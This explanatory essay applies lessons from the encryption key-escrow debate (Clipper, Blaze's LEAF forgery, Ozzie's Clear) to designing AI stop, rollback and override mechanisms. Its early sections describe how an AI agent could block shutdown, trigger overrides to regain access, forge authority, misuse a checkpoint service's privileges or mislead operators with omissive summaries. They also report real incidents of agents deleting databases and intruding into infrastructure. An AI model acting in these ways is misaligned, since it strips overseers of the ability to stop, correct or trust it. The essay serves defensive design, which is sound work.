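# Override and recovery mechanisms that an AI system cannot exploit: what the encryption access debate teaches

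## What is a recovery path, and how could an AI system exploit one?

A recovery path is any privileged means by which people stop, roll back, restore or override a running AI system. It is privileged because it can bypass the system's ordinary rules, for example by ending a task halfway through, discarding an hour of work or permitting something that the settings forbid. People need that power when things go wrong, but an AI system or somebody else might gain from getting hold of the same power. Cryptographers have argued with governments about a similar problem since 1993, namely whether encryption can contain an access path that only authorised parties can use.

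Take a wholesaler that runs an AI agent on its own servers. An agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it acts as well as answers; this one writes to suppliers, places orders and keeps the stock database up to date. The company keeps three recovery paths. The duty engineer can send a stop order, an authorised instruction that ends or pauses the agent's operation. Every hour the servers save a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's memory, its working files and the database, and the engineer can return everything to that earlier state, which is a rollback. The operations manager, lastly, holds an emergency override. Ordinarily the agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, but if the usual supplier's warehouse burns down on a Sunday night, the manager can lift the restriction for an hour and let the agent buy elsewhere. (In other settings an override means that a person replaces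 the system's decision with their own.)

Stop orders and rollbacks usually reduce an agent's power, while this override increases it. An agent intent on finishing its work would have reason to evade a stop order and to bring about the override. A company that guards only against evasion leaves the override open to exploitation.

Regulators ask for much the same paths. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system can interrupt it through a "stop" button and can "disregard, override or reverse the output". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adds the harder condition that operators must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and that the agent must be unable to tamper with the means of doing so. However, Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed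 forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven, none of which fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes checkpoint and rollback as becoming a basic recovery mechanism for agents. Restoring files is easier than undoing actions that have already affected the outside world. If the wholesaler's agent has placed forty orders since the last checkpoint, restoring that checkpoint will not cancel them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore defines rollback as a return to an earlier checkpoint together with compensating actions for whatever has already taken effect. For the wholesaler, that would mean cancelling the forty orders.

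### Why people build them

The most obvious reason is error. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a declared freeze that was supposed to rule out any change. The freeze was nominally a stop order, but evidently nothing forced the agent to obey it.

Safeguards can also fail by raising false alarms. Suppose the wholesaler's fraud monitor halts the agent on the busiest morning of the year because a legitimate supplier has changed its bank. Someone must be able to investigate and let work resume, or the false alarm itself disrupts the business. This is even more important when a safeguard fails closed, meaning that it blocks operation whenever part of it is missing or broken.

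Perez uses a simple recovery path, the red button that stops an escalator, to show how hard it is to publicise one enough for rescue without inviting misuse. In February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing got caught in it. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, although it was marked, and he died ten days later. Decades earlier, Washington's transit authority had avoided publicising its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled someone.

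People also lose keys. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which all three trustees had to contribute a key to decrypt the result. One trustee permanently lost a key, and the association had to void the vote, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to read the ballots, but this also meant that the other two could not recover the result. NDTV reported that two of the three keys will now suffice, so the next election can survive the loss of one key, but two trustees could collude to read the ballots. Keeping spare copies of the keys would also have guarded against loss, but the copies could have been stolen.

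If nobody can lift a restriction, any mistake in it is permanent. For example, if the wholesaler built a payment restriction this way, a typing error in the approved list would bind the company for as long as the agent ran.

Finally, people may discover harm too late to undo it from a checkpoint. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and by Perez's account OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own agents. If the wholesaler keeps only the latest forty-eight hourly checkpoints, they cover two days. If someone discovers after four days that the agent has been corrupting the stock database, the wholesaler has no clean copy to restore.

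### Five forms of exploitation

An AI system exploits a recovery path when it blocks the path, triggers it, forges the authority behind it, uses the path's privileges for another purpose, or sways the people who decide whether to use it.

Blocking is the form most people picture. The engineer sends the stop order and the agent keeps running, or the engineer tries to restore the two o'clock checkpoint and finds it gone. Theorists have long expected this of goal-directed systems, because almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running. In experiments that Perez reviews, some leading models interfered with their own shutdown in up to 97% of runs, but the experimenters had engineered the scenarios to create a dilemma. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour it covered. Nobody yet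 has a rate for real deployments. Human attackers have also targeted safety mechanisms. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They noticed it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

An agent might trigger a recovery path that exists to restrain it because doing so could restore access it has lost. Suppose the engineer withdraws the agent's access to a bank account at 2:20. If the agent can set off a rollback to 2:00, it may regain that access. The benefit of triggering an override is more obvious, because an override lifts a restriction directly. If the company's rules automatically lift the payment restriction whenever stock falls below a certain level, the agent, which does the ordering, could trigger the override by letting stock run low. Perez cites theorems by the philosopher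 Elliott Thornley, according to which agents that meet fairly modest conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent the pressing of a shutdown button, or in some cases to cause it, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways.

Forgery makes an order appear to come from somebody entitled to give it. For example, the agent writes a message lifting the restriction and signs it with the manager's name. Clear real-world examples of forged stop orders involve people rather than AI systems, and several come from railways. In 2023 saboteurs in Poland halted trains by radio. The stop signal was three tones, and the trains could not check who sent them, so about $30 of equipment was enough, according to an expert quoted in Schneier's *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains*. On 5 April 2026 an alarm from a maintenance department's handheld radio brought three high-speed trains in Taiwan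 to an emergency stop for twenty minutes. Taipei Times (2026) reported that investigators were looking into allegations that a student had got into the radio network.

AI agents can themselves be fooled by forged authority. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers probed a set of agents for two weeks, and one agent obeyed a shutdown request from someone who had simply adopted its owner's display name. A company cannot rely on a shutdown mechanism that anyone can trigger by using the right name.

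In the fourth form, an agent uses the recovery path's powers for purposes unrelated to recovery, while the path itself keeps working. A recovery path needs wide powers to do its job. The wholesaler's checkpoint service has to read every file on the servers, including the payroll, which the agent should not see, and be able to overwrite the live database. An agent that gains the use of the service's account gains those powers too. Since the checkpoints still appear every hour, nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

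The agent may instead leave the override mechanism alone and influence the people who operate it. The manager who decides about the override late on a Sunday relies on an incident summary that the agent quite possibly wrote. The summary could mislead her without a false statement, by omitting the approved supplier who still has stock. According to Perez, a central difficulty for any law of stopping is that the system can corrupt the evidence on which a decision to stop it depends. Repetition also wears people down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity identify "approval fatigue" as a core weakness, because people who face a constant stream of confirmation prompts start to approve without looking.

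Accidental damage to a recovery path counts too. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent at PocketOS, a small software firm, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, with one call to the cloud provider. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent had hit a credential mismatch while working on a test environment, and it used an access token with permissions far beyond what the task needed. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one deletion removed both. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reported that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed that arrangement more than the agent's judgement. Calling an accident an exploit stretches the word a little, but the company loses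 its backups either way. Keeping the backups, and the power to delete them, out of the agent's reach is much of the remedy in both cases.

### Proving who gave the order

Cryptography has a good defense against forgery in particular, based on pairs of keys. A key is a very large number that a program uses in a calculation. In public-key cryptography, each person has a public key, which anyone may have, and a matching private key, which the owner keeps secret. Working out the private key from the public one would take an impractical amount of computation. LaCurts (2025) explains in *Recitation 25*, an MIT teaching note, that the sender encrypts a secret with the recipient's public key, and the recipient decrypts it with the private one.

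A digital signature uses a key pair to prove where a message came from. The manager's device computes a code from the text of the order and her private key. Anyone with her public key can check that the code matches both the text and the key, and nobody without the private key can produce a matching code. If someone changes "one hour" to "ten hours" in the order, the check fails.

Signatures suit the wholesaler because they keep the secret off the server. A password passes through the server every time somebody types it in, so an agent that can observe the server closely enough may learn it. With signatures, the server needs only the manager's public key, while the private key stays on a device that the agent cannot reach. The agent could read every file on the server and still be unable to sign an order. But anyone who can replace the manager's public key with their own can issue orders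 that pass the check, so the public key must be protected from changes even though it doesn't need to be secret.

A signature alone does not prevent an old order from being reused. Suppose the manager signed an order last month lifting the restriction for an hour, and a copy may still be in a log. The signature is genuine, so it would pass the check again today. A nonce, a random number used only once, prevents this. When the manager asks for an override, the server generates a new number, long enough that it will in practice never recur, and sends it to her device. The device signs the order and the number together. The server checks the signature and confirms that the number is the one it just issued, then carries out the order and marks the number as used. If last month's order is sent again, the server rejects it because it contains an old number.

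Railway systems in Poland and the United States have lacked these precautions. The Polish signal was the same three tones every time, so anyone who had heard it could repeat it. American trains have a device at the rear that takes brake commands by radio. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that weak authentication could let an attacker send such commands, causing a sudden stop or even brake failure. NIST's *CVE-2025-1727* (2025), the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database, records that the system relies on a checksum, a figure computed from the message to reveal garbling in transmission. Anyone can compute a checksum without knowing a secret, so a correct one is no evidence of who sent the command.

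Signatures do little to prevent the other forms of exploitation. They cannot get a blocked order through, and a manager whom the agent has misled still produces a valid signature. But losing a signature key does less harm than losing the only key that decrypts a file, because the owner can revoke the signature key and obtain a new one with the same rights, while the file cannot be recovered. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) therefore concluded in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that recovering signature keys is "simply never required".

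### The same question in encryption

That risk gives the owners of encrypted data a reason to want a spare key. Governments have wanted one so that they can read the data of people under investigation. Exceptional access is access to encrypted data by an authorised third party, usually a government. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) takes the term from a 1996 report of the US National Academy of Sciences. One way to provide exceptional access is key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of a key for use under stated conditions, as in the US government's Clipper chip proposal of 1993. In a common variant, which LaCurts describes, the sender's software encrypts a message with a one-off key and then encrypts that key twice, once for the recipient and once for the escrow agent, so that either can open the message.

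An escrow agent's key and the wholesaler's override each bypass a protection that otherwise holds for everybody, which makes each worth stealing. Abelson and colleagues asked in 2015 whether engineers could build exceptional access "without creating unacceptable risk". More generally, for the manager's override as well as the government's key, the question is whether a privileged path can serve only its intended users.

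## What happened when governments asked for encryption they could unlock?

The US government made the first big attempt in 1993, after AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted the call. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, worried that criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. It hurriedly designed a different encryption chip, called Clipper, that let investigators decrypt calls, and the government persuaded AT&T to use that instead.

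The government encouraged people to buy Clipper phones but didn't require it. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so a company needed a special licence to sell it abroad. Products containing Clipper would be exempt. The government also bought the phones itself. The Justice Department alone bought nine thousand, at about $1,000 each, according to *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026).

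### How Clipper worked

At the start of each call, the two devices agreed on an 80-bit session key, used only for that call. The cipher in AT&T's original device had 56-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so guessing a Clipper key would take about 17 million times as many attempts. Users therefore got considerably stronger encryption in return for accepting the government's access.

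That access depended on a block of 128 bits called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which the devices exchanged before the conversation began. The sender's chip assembled it from the chip's serial number (32 bits), an encrypted copy of the session key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits):

LEAF = E_family( serial number, E_unit(session key), checksum )

E_unit means encryption with the unit key, a permanent key unique to that chip. E_family means encryption with the family key, which all Clipper chips shared. Two keyholders, the standards agency NIST and a division of the Treasury, were each to keep a share of every unit key.

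To listen to a call, investigators would record it with its LEAF and decrypt the LEAF with the family key. This would give them the chip's serial number, but the session key inside would still be encrypted with the unit key. They would send the serial number and proof of their authority to both agencies, and each agency would return its share of the unit key. Investigators would then combine the shares, use the unit key to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

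Combining the two shares meant comparing them bit by bit and writing 1 where they differed and 0 where they matched, so shares of 1010 and 0110 would give 1100. If the shares are made randomly, neither one reveals anything about the unit key by itself, so a thief or a corrupt official would need both. But anyone who assembled the unit key could decrypt every recorded call from that device, because the key never changed.

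### How users could shut the government out

A user who could encrypt calls without sending a working LEAF would have the NSA's strong cipher to protect them even from government wiretaps. To prevent this, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had a LEAF that passed a check. The check was weak because the receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could not decrypt the LEAF's copy of the session key to confirm that it was correct. It could test only the checksum, which the sender's chip had computed from the session key and other details of the call.

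Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, used prototype cards from the NSA to test whether a sender could fake a LEAF. The LEAF's 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could generate random strings and test them on his own card until one passed, without involving the recipient. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) measured 38 milliseconds per attempt, so finding a fake that passed would take about 42 minutes on average. Sixty cards working in parallel would need less than 45 seconds. The recipient's chip accepted the fake LEAF, and the encryption worked at full strength. An investigator who decrypted the fake would find a random serial number and a useless key.

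If both users wanted to cheat, they could do so without a search. The recipient's device could generate its own LEAF and load it, so the sender never had to transmit one.

In NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, from June 1994, the government replied that its researchers had known the access feature could be defeated and had accepted this because doing so took "substantial time and trouble". Ferguson (1994), in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*, passed on a fact sheet that explains why the checksum was so short. Manufacturers, worried about noisy lines, had at first opposed any checksum, then accepted one if the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 of those bits. The designers had meant to use 25 for the serial number but needed 32 to accommodate several manufacturers, which left 16 for the checksum.

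NIST had a point about telephones. Each call has a new session key, so the search cannot start before the call does, and few people will wait 42 minutes for a connection. But the delay matters much less for email or stored files. Blaze built a file storage program that cheated in this way, and it worked just like a version that followed the rules, except for the delay, which ran in the background. NIST also remarked that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would more likely use a different encryption product, or encrypt the call a second time. This made Blaze's discovery look less important, but it also exposed a weakness in Clipper, since the people the government most wanted to hear could easily avoid being heard.

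A longer checksum would have stopped the random search. Blaze suggested 32 or 64 bits, which would have required a larger LEAF or fewer bits for its other parts. He also considered having the chip shut down after too many bad LEAFs, but then anyone who could inject noise into the line could have disabled an innocent person's phone. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring Encryption and Potential Mechanisms for Authorized Government Access to Plaintext* (2016), Blaze called the flaws comparatively minor and said the designers could have patched them, though some way of bypassing the escrow would probably have remained.

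Blaze found that Clipper's users could bypass the access path that was supposed to control them, while outsiders gained nothing. He wrote that his techniques left users' security intact and in some sense improved it, because they removed the LEAF as a source of attack. Users had the device in hand, so they could make as many attempts as they liked. The government took no part in the exchange and had to rely on a chip in the user's possession to preserve its access. Clipper is nonetheless often remembered as a back door that let intruders in, and the chipmaker Nvidia has cited it as a warning against putting kill switches in its own products.

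Monteiro notes that nobody ever found a flaw in Clipper that exposed users' encrypted data. That is only weak evidence that the escrow was secure, because the system never became large enough to be a very valuable target. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T was the only company ever to make a full product with Clipper.

Clipper failed mostly for other reasons. Software was becoming able to encrypt data for almost nothing, while Clipper required special hardware. American companies expected foreign customers to refuse a product that the US government could open and their own governments could not. More than 50,000 people signed a petition against it. The government tried software versions of key escrow, but by 2000 it had given up and relaxed the export rules.

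### Why cryptographers objected

Blaze also wrote the 1997 report on key recovery with Abelson and nine other experts. They examined the government's requirements for any key recovery system, rather than individual designs. A system would have to give the government access without the user's knowledge, to calls and messages as well as stored files, within two hours of a request at any time of day, and practically everywhere in the world. They argued that these requirements made key recovery dangerous whichever cipher or escrow arrangement a designer chose. In 2015, after smartphones and encrypted messaging had spread, all eleven reexamined the question with four new co-authors and concluded that the damage would be greater than in 1997.

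One objection concerned forward secrecy, the property that stealing a system's long-term key does not unlock earlier messages. Suppose an intruder spends a year copying a company's encrypted messages and then steals its long-term key. If that key protected all the messages, the intruder can now read the whole year. A system with forward secrecy creates a new key for each conversation and deletes it afterwards, using the long-term key only to prove who is speaking. The intruder then can't read the old messages, because the keys to them no longer exist.

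Escrow requires somebody to keep a key that can open old messages. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that if police need to look back over a year of data, then a year of data is at risk. They said that every known method of escrow was incompatible with forward secrecy. Escrow posed a similar problem for authenticated encryption, in which one temporary key both hides a message and proves that nobody has altered it. An outsider who gets that key to read a message can also forge messages from the sender.

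Another objection was that key recovery would be complex. For each request, a recovery centre would have to check the identity of the officer, the court order, the target and the permitted dates, then find the key, deliver it securely and keep a record. The United States alone had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might make requests. A thief with one officer's signature key could forge requests for many other people's keys. Mistaken or fraudulent requests would be harder to catch because they would be kept secret from the owner of the data, who has the most reason to notice them.

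This was partly a forecast, but escrow designs already had a poor record. The 1997 group noted that researchers had found weaknesses in most proposals to date, including those from the NSA, which the group thought might be the most advanced cryptographic organisation in the world. In *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, Frankel and Yung reported attacks on the Clipper chip and several rival schemes.

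Escrow also puts many secrets in one place. An attacker who wouldn't break into a million phones one by one might work hard to steal a database that opens all of them, and an insider could sell it or use it for blackmail. Companies already guard some very valuable keys, such as those they use to sign software updates. In slides presenting the 2015 argument of Abelson and colleagues, Steven Bellovin, one of the group, granted that protecting such keys may be feasible, but pointed out that companies use them tens of times a year, while an access key would be used tens of times a day or more.

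Engineers normally protect a key like that by keeping it on offline equipment or splitting it among several people. The 2015 group said that the demand for rapid access made both impractical. Clipper's designers had planned to split keys, so it is possible, but two agencies that must answer within two hours, day and night, can hardly keep their shares in vaults. They need staff on duty and a fast system for combining the shares, and an attacker could target that system or the whole key once it is assembled. The 1997 group added that splitting a key in half would at least double the agents' costs, and that the rush would leave little time to investigate a doubtful request.

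The researchers did not object to every spare key. A business may want to recover its own stored files when an employee loses a key or leaves. A few people who know each other can make that decision, nobody needs to hide the recovery from the user, and the business can choose when recovery is available. Governments wanted secret access for thousands of agencies to the data of strangers in many countries, which is much harder to provide. "Keys Under Doormats", published in 2015, suggested that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If American police can open a phone, other governments will ask for the same power, and someone must decide which of them gets it.

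### What happened to access systems in use

Telephone networks offer some real experience with built-in access, because many countries require them to have an interface for police wiretaps. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the interface in a Vodafone Greece telephone switch to tap the phones of 100 senior members of the Greek government. Abelson and colleagues reported in 2015 that the targets included the prime minister and the heads of the defence and justice ministries. The switch already had a way to tap phones, so the intruders only needed to get control of it.

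When the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping requirements, it found security problems in every one submitted. This is more informative than a single scandal because the NSA had not picked switches that had already failed. Chinese agents also broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their own people the Americans were watching.

In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of firewalls, announced that it had found unauthorised code in some of its products that could let an attacker decrypt traffic customers believed was private. The weakness involved Dual EC, a random number generator that supplied the numbers for making keys. Dual EC relies on a fixed public constant, and whoever chooses the constant can also keep a matching secret. With that secret and a sample of the generator's output, they can predict its next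 output and work out the keys. Many researchers suspected that the NSA had designed the standard version to make this possible.

Juniper had used a constant of its own. Stephen Checkoway and colleagues analyzed the software and found that somebody had replaced that constant with a different one in 2012. Almost nothing else had to change. It was like changing the cylinder in a lock, after which the door looks the same but opens to someone else's key. Nobody has publicly shown that Juniper's original constant was a government access path, so this was not necessarily a case of criminals or spies stealing a police key. But it shows that an intruder has to change very little when a system already has a place for a hidden key.

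In 2024, US investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had broken into several American telephone carriers. US law requires carriers to provide an interface for court-ordered wiretaps. In November that year, the FBI and CISA said that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered police requests. The agencies did not say that the intruders had listened to calls through the wiretap interface, so the case is less clear than the Greek one. Even without recordings, a list of people under surveillance is valuable to a foreign spy. In December, CISA advised people at high risk to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, which their carriers could not read.

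None of these networks held encryption keys in escrow. The intrusions are evidence that capable attackers target access paths and sometimes capture them, but we cannot use them to estimate how often a carefully built escrow system would fail. No government has run such a system on a large scale.

### The governments' case

Governments start from the fact that courts have long been able to authorise searches. A British government spokesperson quoted in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) pointed out that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and said that "The online world is no different." In 2015 the prime minister, David Cameron, said the country should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even in an extreme case, with a warrant signed personally by the home secretary.

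James Comey, then director of the FBI, rejected the term "back door". "We want to use the front door, with clarity and transparency," he said, meaning court orders and published rules. He accepted that attackers would exploit any weakness they found, and argued that access should therefore be designed in from the start rather than improvised later. Designing access in early is usually better than improvising it, but it would still require a key that has to remain both secret and quickly available.

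At the National Academies workshop, Richard Littlehale, a Tennessee law enforcement official, said that many companies can read their customers' data and hand it over under a court order, yet are generally regarded as adequately secure. He asked why security should require that only the user have access. Police wanted some improvement in access, he said, not perfect access to everything. Separately, Bud Tribble of Apple said that a permanent access mechanism gives attackers a permanent target, whereas a company can patch an ordinary flaw when it finds one. That is a good reason for Apple to offer stronger protection, but it is less clear that every service without it is dangerously insecure.

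People also disagree about how badly encryption has harmed investigations. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, but that did not happen. Blaze points out that in 2010 police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could often find the unencrypted data, or the key, on somebody's computer. Those figures predate late 2014, when Apple, Google and WhatsApp announced strong encryption by default. Comey's complaint came a month after Apple's announcement. Cryptographers have since proposed more careful ways of giving police access, partly because the police have a real problem.

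### The UK order and the EU's plans

The UK's dispute with Apple concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Normally Apple holds the keys to a customer's iCloud data and can open it when the law requires. With the setting on, the keys to most of the data stay on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot open that data for anyone.

In early 2025 the press reported that the British government had issued Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. That February Apple withdrew the setting from British users. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears certain national security cases. After American officials objected, the government reportedly withdrew the notice and then issued another that applied only to users in the UK.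 *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Apple had gone back to the tribunal to fight the narrower order. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with a related claim, confirmed that it had received formal notice of Apple's second complaint.

For nearly two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed, telling the tribunal that even confirming one would damage national security. On 19 November 2026 the three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected that argument and stated that Apple had received a notice, but they agreed that publishing its contents would do harm. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), the judges inferred that the government had itself authorised some of the briefings behind the press reports, so official confirmation would tell its adversaries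 little.

The judges have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple questions whether the Investigatory Powers Act lets the government regulate the security a company offers its customers, and whether the interference with privacy goes further than necessary. The parties are aiming for a hearing in the first half of 2027. As of 21 November 2026, new users in Britain still could not turn the setting on. Those who already had it will eventually have to turn it off to keep their accounts, though Apple had set no deadline.

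The government says that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain an ability it already had. That is true in a sense, because Apple has always held the keys to ordinary iCloud accounts. Apple has stopped offering British customers the version for which it holds no keys and, as far as outsiders can tell, has not built a special key for the British police. This avoids the engineering problem the cryptographers described, but British users lose the extra protection against anyone else who gets into Apple's servers. The 2015 group had asked governments to let outside experts examine their demands before making any rules, but experts cannot do that here because the contents of the notice are secret.

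The European Union has focused mostly on a different method, client-side scanning, in which software on a person's own phone checks messages or pictures before the phone encrypts them, so nobody needs a key. A proposed regulation against child sexual abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control", would originally have allowed authorities to require this scanning. Monteiro reports that by February 2026 negotiators had removed the language that made scanning mandatory, although some critics feared that other provisions could bring it back. The European Commission has also kept the question of keys open. In June 2025 it promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, to identify ways of giving police lawful access to encrypted data without weakening cybersecurity.

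## Which designs tried to make such access safe?

Several engineers and cryptographers did not accept the 2015 group's conclusion. From 2018, they published designs meant to give police access without creating a central database of keys or making mass surveillance easy. The best known dealt only with locked phones that police had already seized, not with messages travelling over a network.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019) explains why safe access is easier to design for phones than for messages in transit. Its working group included a former general counsel of the FBI, a former deputy director of the NSA and two of the 2015 cryptographers, Susan Landau and Ronald Rivest. If the key to a phone's data stays on the phone, and nobody can extract it without holding the phone, attackers may open the phones they steal but cannot open millions at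 once. If attackers could extract keys remotely, they could automate the theft, and users would be no safer than with a central database of keys. For messages in transit, the group found no approach that seemed "reasonably promising".

### Keeping the key on the phone

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed a design called Clear. The manufacturer generates a key pair, puts the public key in its phones and keeps the private key in a vault. Each phone generates a secret PIN that can unlock it, encrypts the PIN with the public key and stores the result. Police who have seized a phone and obtained a warrant make a special gesture on the lock screen to display the encrypted PIN as a QR code. They send the code to the manufacturer, whose staff check the request, decrypt the PIN in the vault and send it back. When police enter the PIN, the phone unlocks, and a chip inside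 permanently stops it from altering its stored data or connecting to a network.

Police could not use Clear remotely. They also could not open a phone and return it to keep watching its owner, because the phone would no longer work and the owner would know someone had opened it. According to Steven Levy's 2018 *Wired* article, Ozzie responded to worries about the vault by saying he thought Clear added no new weakness, since manufacturers already protect the keys that sign their software updates, and the theft of one of those could put billions of users at risk.

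In January 2018 Ozzie presented the design to about fifteen people at Columbia University. Eran Tromer, a cryptographer, found a serious flaw during the talk. Several security experts, including Bellovin, had seen the design a few months earlier and missed the flaw, as he admits in *An Evaluation of the Ozzie Proposal*.

In *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol*, Tromer (2018) describes how a criminal could use the police to unlock a stolen phone. Suppose the phone belongs to an executive. The criminal makes the special gesture, copies the QR code, programs a second phone to display the same code, and leaves the second phone at a staged crime scene. The police find it, get a warrant and send the code to the manufacturer. They type the PIN they receive into the second phone, which transmits it to the criminal, who uses it to unlock the executive's phone. The police and the manufacturer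 have both followed the procedure, and the second phone can show invented contents so that nobody becomes suspicious.

The trick works because the manufacturer cannot tell whether a code belongs to the phone the police are holding. A criminal would have to repeat it for every victim, so it would not expose phones in bulk. Tromer thought that better authentication, combined with tamper-resistant hardware or measurements of signal delay, might prevent it but would make the system more expensive and fragile. Ozzie conceded the flaw but said it could be fixed. Tromer also objected to Clear's basic procedure, which requires investigators to switch on a suspect's device and trust what it displays. Forensic investigators avoid switching on such a device because it may run anything its owner has put there.

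Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University and another of the 2015 group, was more worried about the vault. In Cryptography Engineering's *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie's "Clear" Proposal* (2018), he pointed out that Apple alone had about a billion active devices. If someone secretly copied Apple's private keys, disabled phones would be almost the only sign of the theft, so the design would depend on a chip that attackers could not bypass. Apple had put secure processors in its phones since 2013, partly to limit how many passcodes anyone could try, but by April 2018 two companies were selling police tools that got around them. Ozzie suggested replacing the vault's keys periodically so that a theft would not compromise phones forever, which Green thought was worth doing but probably not enough.

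A reader of Green's post raised a different worry, that malware might trigger the chip and disable huge numbers of phones. Another reader replied that malware with that much control could ruin a phone anyway.

Bellovin, Blaze, Dan Boneh, Landau and Rivest rejected Ozzie's comparison with update-signing keys in *Op-ed* (2018). They repeated that an access key in daily use is harder to guard, and added that a thief could use it immediately on a chosen phone. A thief with a signing key would still have to write a malicious update and get the phone to install it. Mayank Varia, a cryptographer at Boston University, has since suggested that manufacturers could unlock phones only as often as they issue updates. Monteiro thinks this weakens the objection about frequent use, although police searching for a missing child could hardly be expected to wait for the next update.

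The five also complained that Clear was only one small piece of a system. Ozzie had not explained, for example, how a manufacturer would recognise genuine police requests. They doubted the need was urgent, since police could already buy a tool that opened 300 locked phones for $15,000, or $50 each. Ozzie said he was only trying to prove that something could work. That is a reasonable reply to people who call access impossible, but Tromer had found a serious flaw even in the piece Ozzie had worked out.

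Stefan Savage, a security researcher at the University of California, San Diego, developed a similar idea in more detail in *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018). The phone stores a copy of the owner's passcode in a component that the phone's software can write to but not read. The design has no master key. To retrieve the passcode, police must keep physical possession of the phone for an extended period and obtain the manufacturer's authorisation for that particular phone.

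The waiting period protects people from anyone who gets hold of their phone briefly, such as a jealous partner who takes it while they sleep. It also makes mass surveillance impractical, because police would have to seize and keep everybody's phone. If police have tried to unlock a phone, it displays a notice when it starts up. Savage saw the manufacturer as an outside check on the police, and one that the phone's owner already trusts.

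The manufacturer would still hold valuable authorisation keys, which an employee might misuse or an outsider might obtain by deception. Savage answered that the company could log every use and require several people to act together. A thief who got the keys would also need the phone. Savage's design is safer than Clear on this point, but it does not fully solve Tromer's problem. Monteiro notes that Savage outlined possible defences without building them into a complete protocol. The Carnegie group called Savage's principles good but incomplete, and used them as the starting point for its own.

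### Making access costly

If a company decides whether to open a phone, the public has to trust it to refuse improper requests. *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* (Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler, 2019) proposed a design in which no single authority can open a phone. Each phone secretly picks other people's phones at random to act as its "access delegates", without learning whose they are. Police who want to open the phone must first persuade a group of custodians, such as courts, civil rights groups and universities, to identify the delegates. The custodians cannot open the phone themselves. Police must then track down the delegates' phones in person and get a digital signature from each until they have enough to unlock the phone.

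To open one phone in Boston, officers might have to visit a teacher in Oregon and a retired couple in Florida. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler call this a social cost. They argue that a cost in money or staff would not be enough, because a government can always increase its budget. The social cost makes heavy use hard to hide. If each unlocking required ten delegates, police who opened 10,000 phones would have to make 100,000 requests to members of the public.

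Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler concede that their scheme would not protect people if police could secretly coerce all the custodians or routinely silence the delegates. It needs independent institutions, so it may be useless under a totalitarian government. It also needs an honest manufacturer and a secure processor in every phone. Green had already pointed out how hard it is to build a processor that attackers cannot defeat. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler did not expect police to prefer their scheme to an ordinary back door.

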